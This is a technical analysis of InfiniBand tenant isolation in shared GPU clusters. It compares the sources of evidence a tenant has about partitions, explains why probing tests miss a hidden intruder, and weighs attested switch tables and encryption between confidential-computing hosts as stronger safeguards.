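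Ordinary statements about isolation are easier to find. Microsoft, for example, tells Azure customers that a scale set, its name for a group of virtual machines, is the isolation boundary, and that machines in different sets are isolated from each other. This describes what Microsoft intends but includes no evidence that a particular fabric works that way.

An outside audit is better evidence because the auditor has less reason to hide a fault. Nanos and colleagues also interviewed providers and their customers about things that tests cannot check, such as how a provider manages firmware. But SemiAnalysis ran its tests from a customer's position, so the tests had much the same limits as a tenant's own. The providers also supplied the clusters, and a dishonest provider could prepare a special cluster for the auditor.

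### The evidence compared

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who signs it | What it shows | How fresh it is | Could a dishonest operator fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port's partition table | The tenant's adapter | Nobody | The port's own memberships | Current when read | Hard on a whole server, easier on a virtual machine |
| Tests between the tenant's servers | The tenant | Nobody | Whether those servers can communicate | Current when run | Hard, but success does not show isolation |
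| SA query | The operator's software | Nobody | Hosts, paths and sometimes routes | Current, if the answer is true | Yes |
| Topology discovery | Each switch and adapter | Nobody | Devices, links and readable settings | Current when run | Yes, by altering firmware or replies |
| Adapter's firmware version | The adapter's firmware | Nobody | The version it reports | Current when read | Yes, with altered firmware |
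| Adapter attestation | The adapter | The adapter, with a key certified through NVIDIA | Firmware, some configuration and debug tokens | Recent, if the tenant chose the challenge | Not the contents, but it could use another adapter's report |
| Switch quote | The switch's TPM | The TPM, with a key certified through NVIDIA | Start-up software, and later programs if logging is on | Recent signature, but the start-up values date from the last restart | Not the contents, but it could use another switch's quote |
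| UFM's security score | The operator's software | Nobody | Problems in the operator's settings | From the last time the operator ran it | Yes |
| Operator's statement | The operator | At most the operator | What the operator promises | From the date of the statement | Yes |
| Third-party audit | The auditor | At most the auditor | Faults in the clusters tested | From the date of the test | Partly, by preparing the cluster |

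Hardware signs only the adapter report and the switch quote, and neither covers partitions or routes. The evidence about partitions and routes is unsigned or depends on the operator.

### Why a clean test proves little

An InfiniBand subnet has about 49,000 possible port addresses. A tenant could send a test packet with its own P_Key to each one within seconds. A reply from an unknown port would prove that a stranger could communicate with the tenant's partition.

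If nobody replied, a stranger could still be in the partition, because a server can receive a packet without answering it. A device that copies or alters the tenant's traffic in transit, like device X in the earlier example, would not answer either. Tests like this are therefore much better at finding mistakes than at finding someone who wants to stay hidden. The two faults that SemiAnalysis found were apparently mistakes that nobody had tried to conceal.

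The subnet manager can also change the tables after the test. If a dishonest operator lets another server into the tenant's partition for 10 minutes a day, and the tenant runs a test at 24 random moments each day, the chance of catching the intrusion on a given day is only about 15%, even if the test always detects a server that is present. A fixed hourly schedule could be worse, because the operator could learn it and avoid the test times.

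Testing once a minute would catch every 10-minute opening, but an intruder who already knew the memory key and connection details might need only a fraction of a second to write to a host's memory. The operator may also notice the tests. Queries to the SA go to the operator's own software, and a burst of packets to thousands of addresses would probably show up in the switches' counters.

### How hardening hides the fabric

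The settings that protect a fabric from hostile tenants also prevent honest ones from inspecting it. The SMP firewall stops a rented server from sending the packets needed for topology discovery. NVIDIA acknowledges that when M_Keys are set to protection level 2, diagnostic programs that use these packets cannot work without the right key.

NVIDIA's enhanced trust model for the SA has a similar effect. When an operator turns it on, a tenant without the SA_Key can still ask for the path between two ports it names, join multicast groups and register services, but it can no longer ask for a list of hosts or for the switches' forwarding tables. In NVIDIA's runbook for shared clusters, operators turn on this model, protection level 2 and the key that protects the vendor's diagnostic commands.

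The SA silently drops requests it no longer allows, so the tenant's query times out, as it would if the SA were overloaded or the operator were hiding something. If a tenant can map the whole fabric, it has found a security problem, but getting no reply doesn't tell it whether the fabric is well protected.

The operator can't solve this by lending its keys to the tenant. NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.9.0* (2023) tells users to give the program the directory where the subnet manager stores all devices' keys. An M_Key has no read-only version, so a tenant with those files could also reconfigure the fabric. Protection level 1 would allow reading without a key, but every host that can send SMPs could then read the settings, including other tenants' partition memberships.

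A tenant with root access may still be able to confirm that the SMP firewall is on in its own adapter, using a query command that NVIDIA provides. This would show that the tenant's own server cannot pose as the subnet manager, but the tenant needs to know whether its neighbours' servers have the same restriction.

### What sufficient evidence would need

Suppose a tenant rents only hosts A and B and wants proof that no other tenant can use its partition, 0x0010. Convincing evidence would need at least five things:

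1. An attested subnet manager. The server that runs it would sign a record of the program and the settings it had loaded. This would expose an altered manager, but not an administrator who had entered the wrong GUID in a partition list.
2. Tables signed by the switches. Each switch would sign the partition tables of its host ports and its forwarding entries for A and B, so the tenant would not depend on the manager's own record. The evidence would have to cover every switch, because one missing switch could let a stranger in.
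3. A link to the tenant's own ports. A's adapter and the switch port at the other end of its cable would each have to prove that they held the keys in their certificates. Otherwise the operator could present genuine tables from switches that the tenant does not use.
4. Freshness. A random challenge would not be enough, because the tables may have changed and changed back since the previous report. A switch could add every change to a protected register, much as a TPM does with programs. The tenant would then need a log to distinguish routine changes of route from suspicious ones.
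5. Privacy for other tenants. Complete tables would reveal how many servers the other tenants have and where they are. An attested program could read all the tables and sign only the answer, such as a statement that partition 0x0010 has exactly two host ports, A's and B's.

Even all five checks together would miss a device spliced into an ordinary cable between two switches, because no table would change. To guard against this, the switches would also have to authenticate each other, or the hosts would have to encrypt their data.

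A search of arXiv found no proposal that supplies this evidence for InfiniBand, but the search was too narrow to rule out a commercial product or a paper published elsewhere. The nearest match was *TruSDN* (2017), a framework for software-defined networks, in which a central controller programs the switches. It aims to let cloud tenants run their work on network equipment they have reason to trust. It requires attestation of each switch before the switch joins the network, hardware protection for the switch's keys, encrypted traffic within a tenant's domain, and protection for the controller against devices that send it false information about the network. An InfiniBand version would need support from the switch vendor, because only the switching chip or its firmware could report the tables actually in use.

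*Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) suggests how a program could produce the private answer in the last item. It describes a tool that checks isolation between tenants by analysing a network's configuration. In one evaluation, each tenant had ten virtual machines, five of which were supposed to refuse connections from other tenants. Unlike a test packet, this analysis can show that the configuration permits no forbidden connection. But the cloud provider runs the tool on its own configuration, so a tenant would still need proof that the provider used the real tables and reported the result truthfully.

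Nanos and colleagues report that frontier AI labs rent whole clusters without the provider's software and generally give the provider only read-only access. A lab that also ran the subnet manager on its own fabric would not need the operator's evidence about partitions, but it would still depend on the switch firmware and on whoever had physical access to the cables. Smaller tenants on shared fabrics cannot run the subnet manager themselves.

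### Encryption between attested hosts

Tenants could instead rely less on the fabric by encrypting their traffic. Before exchanging data, each host would prove to the other which software it was running, and the two would then agree on encryption keys. A switch, a device on the cable or an outsider in the partition could no longer read the data or change it unnoticed. The operator could still cut the connection, slow it down, or infer from the size and timing of packets when a training job was running. Tenants would also have to give up SHARP for this traffic, because switches cannot add up encrypted gradients.

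NVIDIA's confidential computing mode provides part of this protection, but not on InfiniBand. It protects data from the server's operator and lets a GPU prove its state to an outsider. On the older Hopper GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), jobs that use several GPUs get encryption on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, but not on NVLink. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on one server with eight GPUs. Well-configured inference ran about 1% to 3% slower, and training in the usual 16-bit format took 10% to 13% longer. They assumed the mode was secure and did not measure traffic between servers.

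Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets an adapter read and write GPU memory directly. According to Asad and Grunseid, data for another server has to pass through the processors' memory at both ends. Software on the hosts would then have to encrypt it before the adapter sent it over InfiniBand. In their tests, the encrypted path between one GPU and its processor carried about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link can carry.

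Adapters might take over some of this work. NVIDIA lists hardware acceleration for IPsec, TLS and PSP encryption on its ConnectX-9 adapter, but these protocols normally protect IP traffic, and it is unclear whether the adapter can encrypt native InfiniBand packets. A tenant could send IP traffic over InfiniBand and encrypt that, but Red Hat warns that this is slower than using RDMA directly. A newer standard, TDISP, would restore the fast path within each server by letting a GPU and an adapter join the protected virtual machine and exchange data directly. However, Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support TDISP, and the data would still need encryption on the InfiniBand links.
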